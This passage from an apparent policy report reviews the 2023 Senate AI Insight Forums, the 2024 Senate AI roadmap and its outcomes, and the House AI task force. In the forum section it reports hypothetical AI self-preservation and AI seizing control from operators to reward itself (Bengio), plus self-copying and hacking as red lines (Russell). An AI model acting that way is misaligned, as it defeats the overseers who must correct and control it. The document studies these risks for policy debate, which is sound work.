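Russell, who co-signed the pause letter, rejected the question. He told Miller that doom is "not a probability, it's a decision problem", unlike predicting the weather. A forecaster cannot change whether it rains, but Congress may be able to change the chance of an AI disaster. Someone who expects strict regulation could therefore give a low p(doom) and still think that regulation is essential, which a single number would not show. Schumer would have learned more by asking for two numbers, one assuming Congress acts and one assuming it does not.

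*Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* works through one way that AI might cause human extinction over the next hundred years. Ng puts the chance that a leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity at less than 0.1%. He gives a less than 1% chance that other leading systems then fail to raise the alarm or stop it, and a less than 1% chance that the rogue system gains the means to kill everyone. Multiplying the three gives a chance of less than 1 in 10 million, which is more than a million times lower than the odds of dying in Russian roulette. If Ng is right, Congress can reasonably focus on other problems.

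Ng offered this to illustrate a method and admitted that he had made debatable assumptions. The method is useful because it lets people see which step they disagree about. However, the chance of each step has to be estimated given that the earlier steps have happened. A system capable of going rogue might also be good at hiding it, and the other leading systems might share its flaws. If the second and third chances were 50% instead of 1%, the answer would be 1 in 4,000. The calculation also covers only one scenario, so any other route to extinction would add to the total.

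Russell told Miller that a number of guests put their p(doom) at zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. He was a little surprised that the senators had invited them to discuss extreme risk. Outsiders cannot check this pattern because the hosts did not publish the answers, and the written statements only partly fit it. Ng and Casado, who work for firms that invest in AI, both dismissed the fear of extinction. But Kaplan and Mądry, whose employers build the models that a strict law would cover, both wrote that catastrophic risk deserves serious preparation. Even if the pattern held perfectly, it would not show that financial interests influenced the guests' beliefs, since people who already think AI is safe are more likely to invest in it.

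Ng made a similar accusation against the other side, writing that some large companies stoke fear to get rules that keep out competitors, and that nonprofits "create phantoms" to raise money to fight them. Guests told Miller that attendees quickly dismissed the theory that companies such as OpenAI wanted regulation to limit competition.

### Who should have to prove what

The guests' biggest practical disagreement was over who should bear the burden of proof when evidence is uncertain, which is the third test of an innovation-first process. Bengio and Russell wanted Congress to place it on developers.

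Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, compared a powerful AI system to a new drug, which the manufacturer must show to be safe. A company planning a potentially catastrophic model would have to show that it was safe before fully training or deploying it. The government could stop development, and a regulator would hold a one-way off-switch. Since nobody knows exactly what a model can do before it exists, Bengio would use the computing power used in training as a rough guide to which models need control. He also wanted a regulator, rather than a chief executive, to decide whether a company may release a powerful model for anyone to download.

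Bengio gave several reasons why people might lose control of such a system. Someone could deliberately tell it to preserve itself above all else. Developers do not know how to reliably give a system the goals they want, and one trained with rewards might take control from its operators to reward itself. He conceded that people can be only so confident about dangers that researchers have not reproduced in a laboratory, but he thought the size of the possible loss justified acting anyway. He also wanted several publicly funded nonprofit labs, spread across democracies, so that if one AGI went rogue, the others could help defend against it.

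Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, proposed a similar burden of proof but applied it to the release of a system. If a model can become dangerous during training, Russell's rule would apply too late, though Bengio's might not. Russell cited nuclear power, aviation and medicine as precedents. He thought "safe" was too vague a requirement to prove, so he suggested starting with a few "red lines". Developers would have to prove that a system will not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. A system that crossed a line would have to come off the market, and every copy of an open-source model would need code that let the regulator shut it down.

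Russell noted elsewhere in the same statement that chatbots had already defamed real people, so a strict version of the rule would have removed the leading chatbots from sale. He also wrote that their inner workings are largely impossible to understand, so no company could have supplied the proof he wanted in 2023. Companies with products on the market would have seen the rule as much like a ban. Russell saw a benefit in this, because companies would have to do the research needed to make their systems predictable.

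Bourgon went further than either of them. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he wrote that today's systems pose no existential threat, but that extinction is the most likely outcome if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. He therefore wanted an international coalition whose members would agree not to build such AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

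He suggested smaller steps for Congress to start with:

- a new office with the power to license frontier development
- mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities, with the results going to the new AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce, which could halt development in a national security emergency
- a registry of advanced AI chips, recording where they are, who owns them and what they are for.

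Bourgon focused on chips because they are the main hard-to-obtain ingredient of frontier AI. He wanted countries to eventually keep them in a small number of monitored clusters, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. The United States and China would find that very hard to accept, and he acknowledged that his plan would probably need unprecedented global coordination.

### What the companies and the skeptics wanted

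The two frontier companies were more cautious in their requests. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, described Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more dangerous models and a pause in training if the company cannot keep up. He called such policies a possible prototype for regulation but did not ask Congress to pass any. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, explained how OpenAI planned to measure and forecast catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks and models acting on their own. He made no specific request either, although OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate for regulation in May. Bourgon replied to both in his statement, citing Anthropic's policy as an example of a voluntary commitment and arguing that companies have too strong a financial incentive to continue even when the risks are severe.

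Ng favored regulating applications of AI, such as medical devices and self-driving cars, but opposed regulating the underlying models. He wrote that an electric motor can power a blender, a car or an armed drone, and that it makes sense to regulate the weapon but not the motor. He also asked Congress to make large platforms share information with government agencies, academics and journalists, and to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Energy and other agencies to estimate the odds of specific disasters.

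The comparison with motors works well for misuse but less well for loss of control. A motor never acts unless someone builds it into a machine, but Bengio feared systems that make and carry out their own plans, so accepting the comparison means already assuming that he is wrong.

Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, treated "AI doomerism" itself as a threat. He urged Congress to protect open-source AI and warned that licensing would favor big companies over startups and that heavy regulation would help China. He also wrote that the AI industry had solved the "blackbox" problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions. This was false. Kaplan, in his statement for the same session, described reverse-engineering neural networks as a very difficult problem that Anthropic was still working on. The claim matters for policy because a regulator who could see how a model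 reasons could check it for dangerous goals.

Omaar, of a technology policy think tank, took a more moderate view. *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (Omaar, 2023) compared the fear of AGI to the earlier fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists could answer that fear because cosmic rays cause more energetic collisions in nature all the time. Nobody can offer the same reassurance about AGI. Omaar did not want policymakers to ignore the risk, however, and proposed an institute modeled on the search for extraterrestrial life. It would develop tests for AGI, watch for its arrival and prepare a response. The institute would be cheap and would not require skeptics to change their minds, but on Bourgon's view, detecting AGI once it exists may be too late.

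Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, argued that doomsday scenarios can be neither proved nor disproved, and that Congress should start with harms people already suffer, such as racial bias in medical treatment. She still asked for mandatory testing, including before deployment, and stressed the option of not using a system that proves unsafe. Haven and Bengio were therefore closer on testing than their views on extinction suggest. Bell, who leads a civil society group called Fidutam, told Miller that discrimination and disinformation might "snowball" into much larger risks. A testing law might have appealed to both camps, though they would have disagreed about what to test for and who should have the power to stop a release.

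### What the biologists knew

The discussion of biological weapons may have been the best example of experts learning from one another. Titus (2023), in *Written statement of Alexander J. Titus*, wrote that Congress needed to know how much AI adds to the danger already posed by information online. To his knowledge, nobody had made that comparison.

Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*, described an experiment that his company had just helped with, run by the RAND Corporation, a research organization. Teams planned a biological attack on paper. Those with access to a frontier model did significantly better than those with only the internet on the operational side of the plan, but not on the science. Casagrande called the result preliminary because the experiment included few teams.

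He was more worried about the trend. His company had also found older versions of a model significantly worse at answering its questions, so he expected the next generation to make fewer mistakes. He wrote that the same research a year earlier would probably have led him to conclude that the risk was low. Titus, by contrast, warned that fear could lead to restrictions that delay new medicines and cause deaths. Both men wanted better measurements, which Ng and Mądry would also have supported.

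The format left little time to build on such agreements. The hour set aside for solutions allowed about three and a half minutes per guest, and some guests told Miller they wanted more time on them.

### Being invited, being heard and having influence

The hosts included advocates of caution in the forums. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, attended the first. Harris told a reporter on the sidelines that AI could pose an existential threat if it stayed on its current path, according to Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*. Max Tegmark, who helped write the pause letter, attended the second forum and submitted five policy recommendations (Tegmark (2023), *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*). Elon Musk attended the first forum and Bengio and Russell attended the eighth, so people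 who had written or signed the letter took part in three of the nine.

Harris and Raskin had the largest audience, but they shared their session with 29 other guests and some of the world's most famous executives. Bengio, Russell and Bourgon had much more time for their subject, though only six senators heard them. One was the majority leader, who was more useful to them than most of the absent senators because he controlled the floor schedule.

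Bengio and Russell had already testified in public at an ordinary committee hearing on 25 July 2023, before the subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley (U.S. Senate, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2023). The hearing let them make their case to two senators who wanted binding rules, and it produced a transcript. The forum also gave them access to Schumer. Neither Blumenthal nor Hawley appears on Miller's attendance list for the eighth forum.

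Schumer listened, but he may have come away less worried. Axios reported that he told reporters some guests were less alarmed about catastrophic risk than he had expected. The Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence* quoted Young, who said that there were many gradations between "doomsday level" and "not doomsday level" and that he wanted a way to measure them. These are reasonable responses to a divided panel, but they also show how a fair hearing can weaken a warning, because a senator who hears experts disagree has good reason to ask for more study before acting.

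Influence is harder to establish, since it requires some sign that the guests changed what the hosts did. Rounds said after the session that the group had "five or six" bills in mind, but he would not name them because he wanted committees to feel that the ideas were their own. That makes it difficult to trace any bill to a guest. Bourgon's institute kept some access to the Senate. Two days after the roadmap came out, MIRI (2024) sent comments citing Bourgon's forum statement to the office of Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican who was working on a framework for extreme AI risks.

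The roadmap set a spending target of $32 billion, the amount a guest had requested at the first forum. The senators also supported funding for NIST and its AI Safety Institute, as Ng and Bourgon had both wanted, along with many other people. They did not adopt Bengio and Russell's central request, that developers prove their systems safe before release. Instead, they asked committees to work out when testing before deployment should be mandatory.

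## The Senate roadmap: what it would fund and what it asked committees to consider

The AI Working Group published its roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on 15 May 2024. The document has no legal force. It contains no bill text, the Senate never voted on it, and committee chairs could ignore its recommendations. Earlier that month Schumer had said the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan", according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024). Committees would instead turn parts of the roadmap into bills as each part became ready.

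The recommendations fall under eight headings.

| Chapter | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Supporting U.S. Innovation in AI | Reach $32 billion a year for non-defense AI; pay for a long list of research and defense programs |
| AI and the Workforce | Write legislation on retraining; measure job losses; consider easier immigration for skilled scientists and engineers |
| High Impact Uses of AI | Apply existing law to AI and look for gaps; write legislation on AI-generated child sexual abuse material; consider a ban on social scoring |
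| Elections and Democracy | Advance watermarks for AI-generated election content; companies to add protections before the 2024 vote |
| Privacy and Liability | Pass a comprehensive federal privacy law; consider whether liability standards need to change |
| Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, and Copyright | Consider disclosure rules and protection for a person's voice and likeness |
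| Safeguarding Against AI Risks | Consider a risk regime; work out when to require testing before release |
| National Security | Recruit AI talent; review export controls; define AGI; decide when an AI system should be classified |

The innovation chapter comes first and is the longest.

### Where the $32 billion came from

The spending target comes from the March 2021 final report of Eric Schmidt's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the plan for one of the report's chapters, argued that professors were leaving universities for industry, the country was training too few AI specialists, and technical and ethical standards lagged behind the technology. It asked Congress to double non-defense spending on AI research every year, starting from about $1 billion in fiscal year 2020.

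NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* turned this into a schedule: $2 billion in fiscal year 2022, $4 billion in 2023, $8 billion in 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion in 2026. The commission named the agencies that should get the money but did not divide the $32 billion among them, and a note under the table describes all its figures as initial estimates. So the target is the result of five years of doubling rather than a sum of project costs.

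The commission also wanted some of the money to go to research that companies might neglect. Its list includes testing AI systems, assessing their risks, and making AI more general. Bourgon would have welcomed the work on testing and risk, but the effort to make AI more general would have alarmed him.

Spending was far behind schedule when the senators adopted the target. *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024) put spending on non-defense AI research at about $3 billion in fiscal year 2023, of which only $1.8 billion went to projects mainly about AI. Reaching the target meant increasing the total more than tenfold. Federal spending caps ruled out such an increase through the ordinary budget, so the senators asked for emergency appropriations, which had also paid for the CHIPS and Science Act.

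Schumer told reporters that he expected a defense sum "probably about as large as the non-defense", which implies a total of roughly $64 billion a year. The commission had asked for much less for defense. According to *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* (Peterson, 2021), the commission wanted the Pentagon's AI research budget to rise from about $1.5 billion to $8 billion by 2025. Schumer may have been including weapons and equipment as well as research, but he didn't say so.

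The latest official figures for federal AI research funding come from the *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), published by NITRD, the federal program that coordinates and counts government research on computing. The totals are $3.9 billion for fiscal year 2024, an estimated $4.2 billion for 2025 and a proposed $2.8 billion for 2026. These include military research, so the table below subtracts funding for the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) and its research agency, DARPA, in those three years.

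| Fiscal year | NSCAI schedule | Non-defense AI research | Share of schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.1 billion, including some defense money | 78% |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.1 billion | 39% |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (estimate) | 21% |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.2 billion (president's request) | 7% |

The 2023 figure is from an older NITRD page that misleadingly labels its totals "nondefense". Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* found that DARPA and the Pentagon accounted for more than $500 million of the 2025 request in the same series, so the true 2023 share was lower than 78%.

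The senators requested $32 billion for AI across the government. Private investment in American AI passed $109 billion in 2024, but CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* argues that companies underinvest in research whose benefits they cannot keep for themselves, such as work on interpretability, cybersecurity and privacy. That is a good argument for public money on those subjects, but a weaker one for a government-wide total with no fixed share for them.

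### Grading the proposals by firmness

The second test of an innovation-first process is firmness, which is fairly easy to judge from the roadmap's verbs. The firmest requests are to fund a named program or pass a named bill. A request to develop legislation is less firm because it leaves the content open. A committee can satisfy a request to "consider" something by discussing it, and a request to "explore" something by having staff write a memo.

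To give academics more computing power, the roadmap asked Congress to pass and fund the CREATE AI Act (S. 2714), which would establish the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. The bill already existed, so a chair could put it on the agenda for the next markup. On testing dangerous models, the roadmap asked committees for "an analytical framework" specifying when the law should require evaluation before deployment. A committee would have to write the framework, find that some models met its conditions and draft a bill before it could hold a markup.

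The two chapters differ in the same way throughout. The innovation chapter has 32 bulleted requests and the risk chapter has six.

| What the senators asked for | Innovation chapter | Risk chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Fund a program or pass a named bill | 25 | 0 |
| Develop legislation | 1 | 1 |
| Consider legislation or a regulatory regime | 1 | 1 |
| Study, explore or support in some other way | 5 | 4 |

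The innovation chapter also gives a dollar figure and cites four pending bills by number, while the risk chapter does neither. The risk chapter's only request for legislation concerns research and development on AI risks, not rules that would bind developers. The chapter also does not mention the framework for extreme AI risks that Mitt Romney and three other senators had published a month earlier.

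This count somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Spending lists easily get long because every agency has a program to add, and a single strong safety rule would matter more than a dozen grants. The $32 billion recommendation is also weaker than it sounds, because the roadmap encourages appropriators to "continue assessing" how to meet the need.

The senators also firmly supported some restrictions in other chapters. They backed a strong, comprehensive federal privacy law and listed what it should cover, including data brokers and limits on how much data companies collect. They asked committees to develop legislation on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. On these subjects, they could draw on years of earlier bills and a good deal of agreement. They were much less firm about limits on the most capable models and about bias, where they acknowledged only that "some have concerns".

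The roadmap also weakened Schumer's 2023 demand for a law requiring AI systems to be explainable. It asks committees to explore "if and when" such a requirement may be necessary. The forums may have persuaded him that the technology wasn't ready.

### The capabilities-based risk regime

At the start of the risk chapter, the senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that cannot meet industry standards. Compliance would be voluntary, and a company could comply by meeting a weak standard it had helped to write.

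The senators then asked committees to consider a "risk regime", meaning a system for deciding which AI systems get extra scrutiny. They noted that forum guests had proposed several ways to draw the line:

- **By size.** A law can cover any model whose training used more than a certain amount of computing power, or that has more than a certain number of parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training). A regulator can check this before the model is finished, as Bengio wanted. But some large models are harmless, and as methods improve, a small model may become dangerous without crossing the line.
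- **By use.** A law can cover AI in hiring, lending or medicine, whatever model is underneath. This suits existing agencies, and the House task force later leaned this way. It works badly for a general-purpose model that somebody could use for almost anything.
- **By capability.** A law can cover any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. This goes most directly to the danger, but it depends on reliable tests.

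The senators preferred a regime based on capability, which would cover short-, medium- and long-term risks and which Congress or an agency could update as research improved. They asked committees to look for stand-ins where tests could not yet measure a capability directly. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Frazier (2024), for *The Road to Regulating AI*, that she approved of the focus on capability. She said rules aimed at specific capabilities would let most work in AI and biotechnology continue unencumbered, while rules based on computing power would not. She would also have liked Congress to clarify who is liable for models with certain biological capabilities.

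A capability rule still needs some other way to choose which models to test, because a regulator learns what a model can do by testing it. In practice, the first step probably has to be a size threshold, with the capability test deciding what happens next. The senators left room for this by allowing stand-ins for capability "in the interim", but they didn't propose a threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already used one to decide which companies must report their safety tests to the government.

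The senators also attached the conditions that any regime protect companies' proprietary information and allow for continued AI innovation in the United States. In the chapter on transparency, they similarly wrote that disclosure rules should "not inhibit innovation". None of the funding requests, however, depends on Congress first passing a safety rule, as one would expect from a process that puts innovation first.

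The chapter's remaining requests are about gathering knowledge. The roadmap asks committees to support standard methods of testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. It also asks them to investigate how the risks of open-source models differ from those of closed ones, and to explore whether AI companies need a center for sharing information about threats with the government, like those that banks and electric utilities already have.

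The risk chapter favors developers on the third test, the burden of proof. A company may release whatever it likes until a committee has worked out which circumstances justify mandatory evaluation and Congress has acted on the answer. Bengio and Russell had asked for the opposite default.

### The paragraph on AGI

The roadmap discusses AGI most fully in a single paragraph of its national security chapter. The senators recognized "significant" uncertainty about general-purpose systems reaching AGI and noted that people disagree about what the term means. They asked committees to work with experts to define AGI, estimate how likely it is and how large its risks would be, and then develop a policy framework based on that analysis.

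The senators did not say what the risks are. The paragraph does not mention that some researchers expect people to lose control of such a system, a concern raised at the eighth forum. The only other mention of AGI in the policy chapters concerns rival countries. The senators acknowledged that intelligence agencies were monitoring adversaries' work on AI, including AGI, and asked committees to consider legislation to continue that monitoring. There, AGI looks more like a weapon China might get first than a technology that could be dangerous whoever builds it.

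The proposed sequence is sensible for an ordinary policy problem, since Congress would not normally regulate something it could not define. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) makes the strong objection that danger increases with capability along a spectrum and does not begin at a threshold called AGI. Congress can therefore require tests of powerful models while experts still disagree about what AGI means. Researchers had disagreed about that for decades, so a committee that waited for a definition, as the senators' first step literally required, might never have reached the last step.

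Still, the request that Congress estimate the dangers of AGI went further than Schumer's one-page SAFE framework.

### Safety measures in other chapters

Some of the roadmap's most concrete safety proposals are outside its risk chapter, and they are the best evidence that it did more than favor industry.

In the innovation chapter, the senators asked for funding for AI work at NIST, including the new AI Safety Institute. The request was firm, and it served people worried about catastrophe because the institute's job was to work out how to test advanced models. But the senators suggested no amount for the institute, and in the same sentence they asked for money to repair NIST's buildings. The institute could not block a release or make a company submit a model, and the senators did not propose giving it the powers Bourgon had wanted.

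**Weapons of mass destruction.** The same chapter supports emergency money to assess and reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI makes worse. It also supports model evaluation tools at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. A third item would fund both advances in AI-assisted chemical and biological synthesis and safeguards against dangerous pathogens.

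Including the institute, four of the 24 funding priorities deal directly with severe danger, or five with the money to enforce export controls. Classifying them as restraints would not reverse the comparison between the two chapters, but they do show that the senators were willing to be firm about catastrophic misuse when the remedy was spending, though they avoided placing a duty on developers.

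A short item near the end of the national security chapter may be the exception. The senators asked committees to develop a framework for deciding when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. They suggested the Department of Energy's treatment of Restricted Data as a model. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen with no government contract works it out.

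If Congress applied that rule to a frontier model, the company could not sell it to the public or publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and its engineers might need security clearances to keep working on it. No other idea in the roadmap would restrict a developer as severely. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) quotes an objection from Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. He listed the rule and new export control powers among provisions aimed at "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks".

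This is an odd fit for the concerns Bengio and Russell raised. Secrecy protects a model from theft but does not make it controllable, and the government or its contractors could keep developing the same model out of public view, with fewer outsiders able to check their work. The item is also one of the less firm proposals, since it asks only for a framework. The senators were willing to consider very strict control of AI if the threat was a foreign adversary, but they did not yet recommend it.

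### How people reacted

Miller and Hendrix collected statements in the day after the roadmap was published and found that nearly all of those from civil society were negative. Most of the complaints came from civil rights groups and other critics who thought the senators had neglected harms that were already happening. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the document, two of them in the appendix. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union pointed to tenant-screening software that attaches people's criminal and eviction records to others with similar names. He noted that the senators wanted more AI in defense and intelligence without mandatory safeguards for surveillance or watchlists.

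Some of the harshest critics had been guests at the forums. Haven called the roadmap a "warmed-over white paper" of things for Congress to consider or explore. Suresh Venkatasubramanian was disappointed that the senators wanted large investments in narrow technical research after many guests had stressed the need to study how AI affects people. Maya Wiley welcomed the roadmap as a small first step but thought its focus on innovation overshadowed the harms.

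Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, called the forums a "stalling tactic" that had turned momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry. They also warned that the $32 billion could strengthen the companies that own the computing infrastructure. A funding bill could include safeguards against that. The stalling charge is harder to settle because a disappointing result does not prove that anyone intended to stall.

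A coalition that included AI Now and the advocacy group Accountable Tech published a "shadow report", *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (2024), as an alternative to the senators' roadmap. It focused on enforceable rules against harms such as discrimination, mistreatment of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies.

The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the pause letter, was more polite and just as impatient. It praised the senators for taking AGI seriously, then warned that leaving the details to committees could delay legislation until it was too late. In June 2024 the Future of Life Institute offered committees the specifics that the roadmap lacked:

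- Developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems would need a license to release them and would have to prove that they were suitable for release.
- Independent auditors, either employed or accredited by the government, could block a release.
- A model would come under the rules if it crossed any one of several thresholds, for example 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training, 100 billion parameters or a set score on a test of capabilities.
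- A central federal authority would oversee these systems, perhaps starting inside the Department of Energy or the Department of Commerce.
- Developers of the most advanced systems would be strictly liable, which means they would pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

Using several thresholds addresses the weakness of any single one, since a company that trains a dangerous model with little computing power could still cross another. But it would also require audits of a larger number of harmless models.

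AI Now and the Future of Life Institute worry about very different harms, but both wanted companies to show that their products are safe before releasing them.

Business groups were pleased with the roadmap. Arvind Krishna of IBM promised to help carry it out, and Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, liked that it contained no "scaremongering" and no call for a single AI regulator. Omaar thought it would help the United States avoid Europe's mistakes, but she wanted more focus on getting businesses and agencies to use AI.

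Computing researchers approved of the roadmap mainly because of the funding it recommended. The Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan Group of Senators Release Legislative Roadmap Report on Artificial Intelligence Policy* called the roadmap a good development but cautioned readers not to expect too much. It noted that the recommendations were not legislation, that the House might reach different conclusions, and that a change of Senate majority could make the document obsolete.

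According to Frazier, Schumer responded to the critics by saying that committees could still produce bipartisan bills for Congress to pass before the end of 2024.

### What happened to the bills

On the day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee, chaired by Amy Klobuchar, approved three bills on AI in elections. The first would have banned deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates, the second would have required disclaimers on political ads made with AI, and the third would have produced guidance for election officials. The roadmap did not name any of them. Republicans later blocked Klobuchar's attempt to pass the first two on the floor by unanimous consent, and none of the three became law before the election.

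At the end of July the Commerce Committee, chaired by Maria Cantwell, approved a larger group of AI bills, including the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178). The roadmap had cited both in its innovation chapter. The second bill would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, but the roadmap had cited it only for its prize competitions.

The roadmap cites six pending bills. Besides those two, they are the AI Grand Challenges Act, a bill to let small businesses spend federally backed loans on software, a bill to measure the effect of automation on jobs, and a bill whose third section called for a review of AI rules in finance. None of the six had become law when that Congress ended in January 2025, so they all lapsed. Republicans had won the Senate in November, so Schumer lost the power to schedule votes at the same time, much as the CRA had warned.

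The clearest match between the roadmap and a later law concerns intimate images shared without consent, where the senators had only tentatively supported "consideration" of legislation. In May 2025 President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains. Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had sponsored the bill. There is little reason to credit the roadmap, which did not name the bill. The result is also a reason not to read too much into the roadmap's firm language, since the requests that cited bill numbers failed, while this softer one succeeded because it had a sympathetic cause and support from both parties.

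### What happened to the institute and the money

Congress had not written the AI Safety Institute into law, so the Trump administration could change it without a vote. In June 2025, the Department of Commerce renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under voluntary agreements with companies, the center still tests models for dangers such as helping users carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation, lists a House bill from the 2025–26 Congress that begins with a section on the center and would amend the main federal law on AI research.

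Its parent agency, NIST, faced a 28% budget cut for 2026 under the administration's proposal, but Congress was on track to keep funding roughly level, according to the American Institute of Physics. The proposed cuts were aimed mainly at other work, and NIST's reported AI research would have fallen only from about $55 million to $54 million in the NITRD figures.

Federal AI funding never came close to the roadmap's $32 billion target. Congress passed no emergency appropriation for it, and the administration's first budget proposed cuts. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reported a proposed cut of $4.9 billion to the National Science Foundation, one of the agencies that the roadmap relied on most. Under that budget, the foundation's AI research funding would have fallen by about 42%, from $890 million to $517 million. Congress has the final word on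 spending, and NITRD cautions that requests tend to run below what agencies eventually spend. The total for 2026 is therefore probably higher than the $2.2 billion in the table, but meeting the target would take almost fifteen times that amount.

The nearest thing to the senators' cross-government research effort is the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI for science that President Trump launched in November 2025. In July 2026 the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) described commitments from more than 15 agencies for work on subjects such as childhood cancer, new materials and self-running laboratories. Several of these resemble the roadmap's "grand challenges". But the total also covers work on nuclear weapons components, and the announcement gives no timeline for the spending and no figure for how much of it is new. Even if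 all the money were new, civilian and spent in one year, $5 billion would be about 16% of the roadmap's $32 billion. Scientific American covered a hearing where lawmakers asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in National Science Foundation grants that the administration had held up.

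## The House task force: regulation by sector and a focus on demonstrable harms

House leaders started later than Schumer and spread the work among more people. In February 2024, three months before the senators published their roadmap, Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries created the task force and appointed twelve members each. Johnson said they created it to make sure America "continues leading in this strategic arena", according to a release from Jeffries's office.

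The task force's 24 seats were split evenly between the parties, whereas the majority normally takes more than half the seats on a House committee. Neither party could therefore approve a report without the other. The members came from twenty committees, so most committees that might later handle an AI bill had someone on the task force.

### Who ran it and whom they heard

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired the task force. He has a master's degree in AI and ran a video game company before entering politics. His Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, studied computer science and had signed the statement on extinction risk in 2023. Lieu described the members as holding a "wide spectrum of political views", as quoted in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025). Some members did their own research, including Ami Bera,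 a California Democrat and doctor, who asked healthcare organizations for information.

The task force first held panels on particular topics and then roundtables with outside guests. Participants included Sam Altman, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Marc Andreessen, Max Tegmark, Maya Wiley and Amanda Ballantyne, all of whom had already spoken at Schumer's forums. The two chambers therefore heard many of the same arguments, including Tegmark's case for restraint, so a lack of expert warnings probably doesn't explain any difference in their conclusions about catastrophe.

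The task force appears to have had a better relationship with committees. According to the official release, its members wrote the report in consultation with the committees of jurisdiction, whereas some Senate staff had complained of seeing too little of the roadmap in advance. This approach took longer, and the task force delivered its report on 17 December 2024, less than three weeks before that Congress ended and every pending bill lapsed. Its work ended with the report, so any legislation would have to come from a new Congress in which Republicans controlled both chambers.

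### What the report covers

The report runs to 253 pages, according to The Hill's *House task force releases sweeping end-of-year report on AI*. It has 15 chapters with 66 key findings and 89 recommendations. (Kudrin and colleagues give 85 recommendations, as does the cover letter in one copy.)

| Chapter | Main point |
|---|---|
| Government use | Agencies should disclose how they build and use AI, and hire more experts |
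| Federal preemption of state law | Congress should commission a study |
| Data privacy | Privacy laws should apply whatever the technology |
| National security | Congress should oversee military AI, and the Pentagon should train its staff to use it |
| Research, development and standards | The government should keep funding research and help develop ways to evaluate AI |
| Civil rights and civil liberties | People should stay involved in important decisions, and regulators should be able to detect discrimination |
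| Education and workforce | Schools should teach AI skills, and workers need new routes into AI jobs |
| Intellectual property | Congress should clarify how existing law applies and act against deepfakes |
| Content authenticity | No single tool will solve the problem of fake content |
| Open and closed systems | The evidence does not yet justify restricting open models |
| Energy and data centers | The country needs a strong enough power grid |
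| Small business | Small firms need training and lighter compliance burdens |
| Agriculture | Cost and poor internet connections keep farmers from using AI |
| Healthcare | Congress should encourage safe and transparent medical AI |
| Financial services | Regulators need more expertise, and consumer protections should stay |

The longest list of requests for action concerns the government itself. This is a sensible focus for a bipartisan group, because Congress can tell agencies what to disclose without deciding whether to restrict private companies.

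Kudrin and colleagues, one of whom works on federal policy at Google, think the House report goes further than the Senate roadmap. It does explain more, and a congressional aide who knew nothing about AI in farming or banking could learn a good deal from its chapters on those subjects. But the task force endorsed no specific bill, and its research recommendations include no funding target like the senators' $32 billion. On the second test of an innovation-first process, the firmness of its proposals, the House report is less lopsided than the roadmap, mainly because its proposals for promoting AI are less firm.

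Seven principles run through the chapters. The task force wanted policymakers to:

1. identify whether an AI issue is new
2. promote innovation
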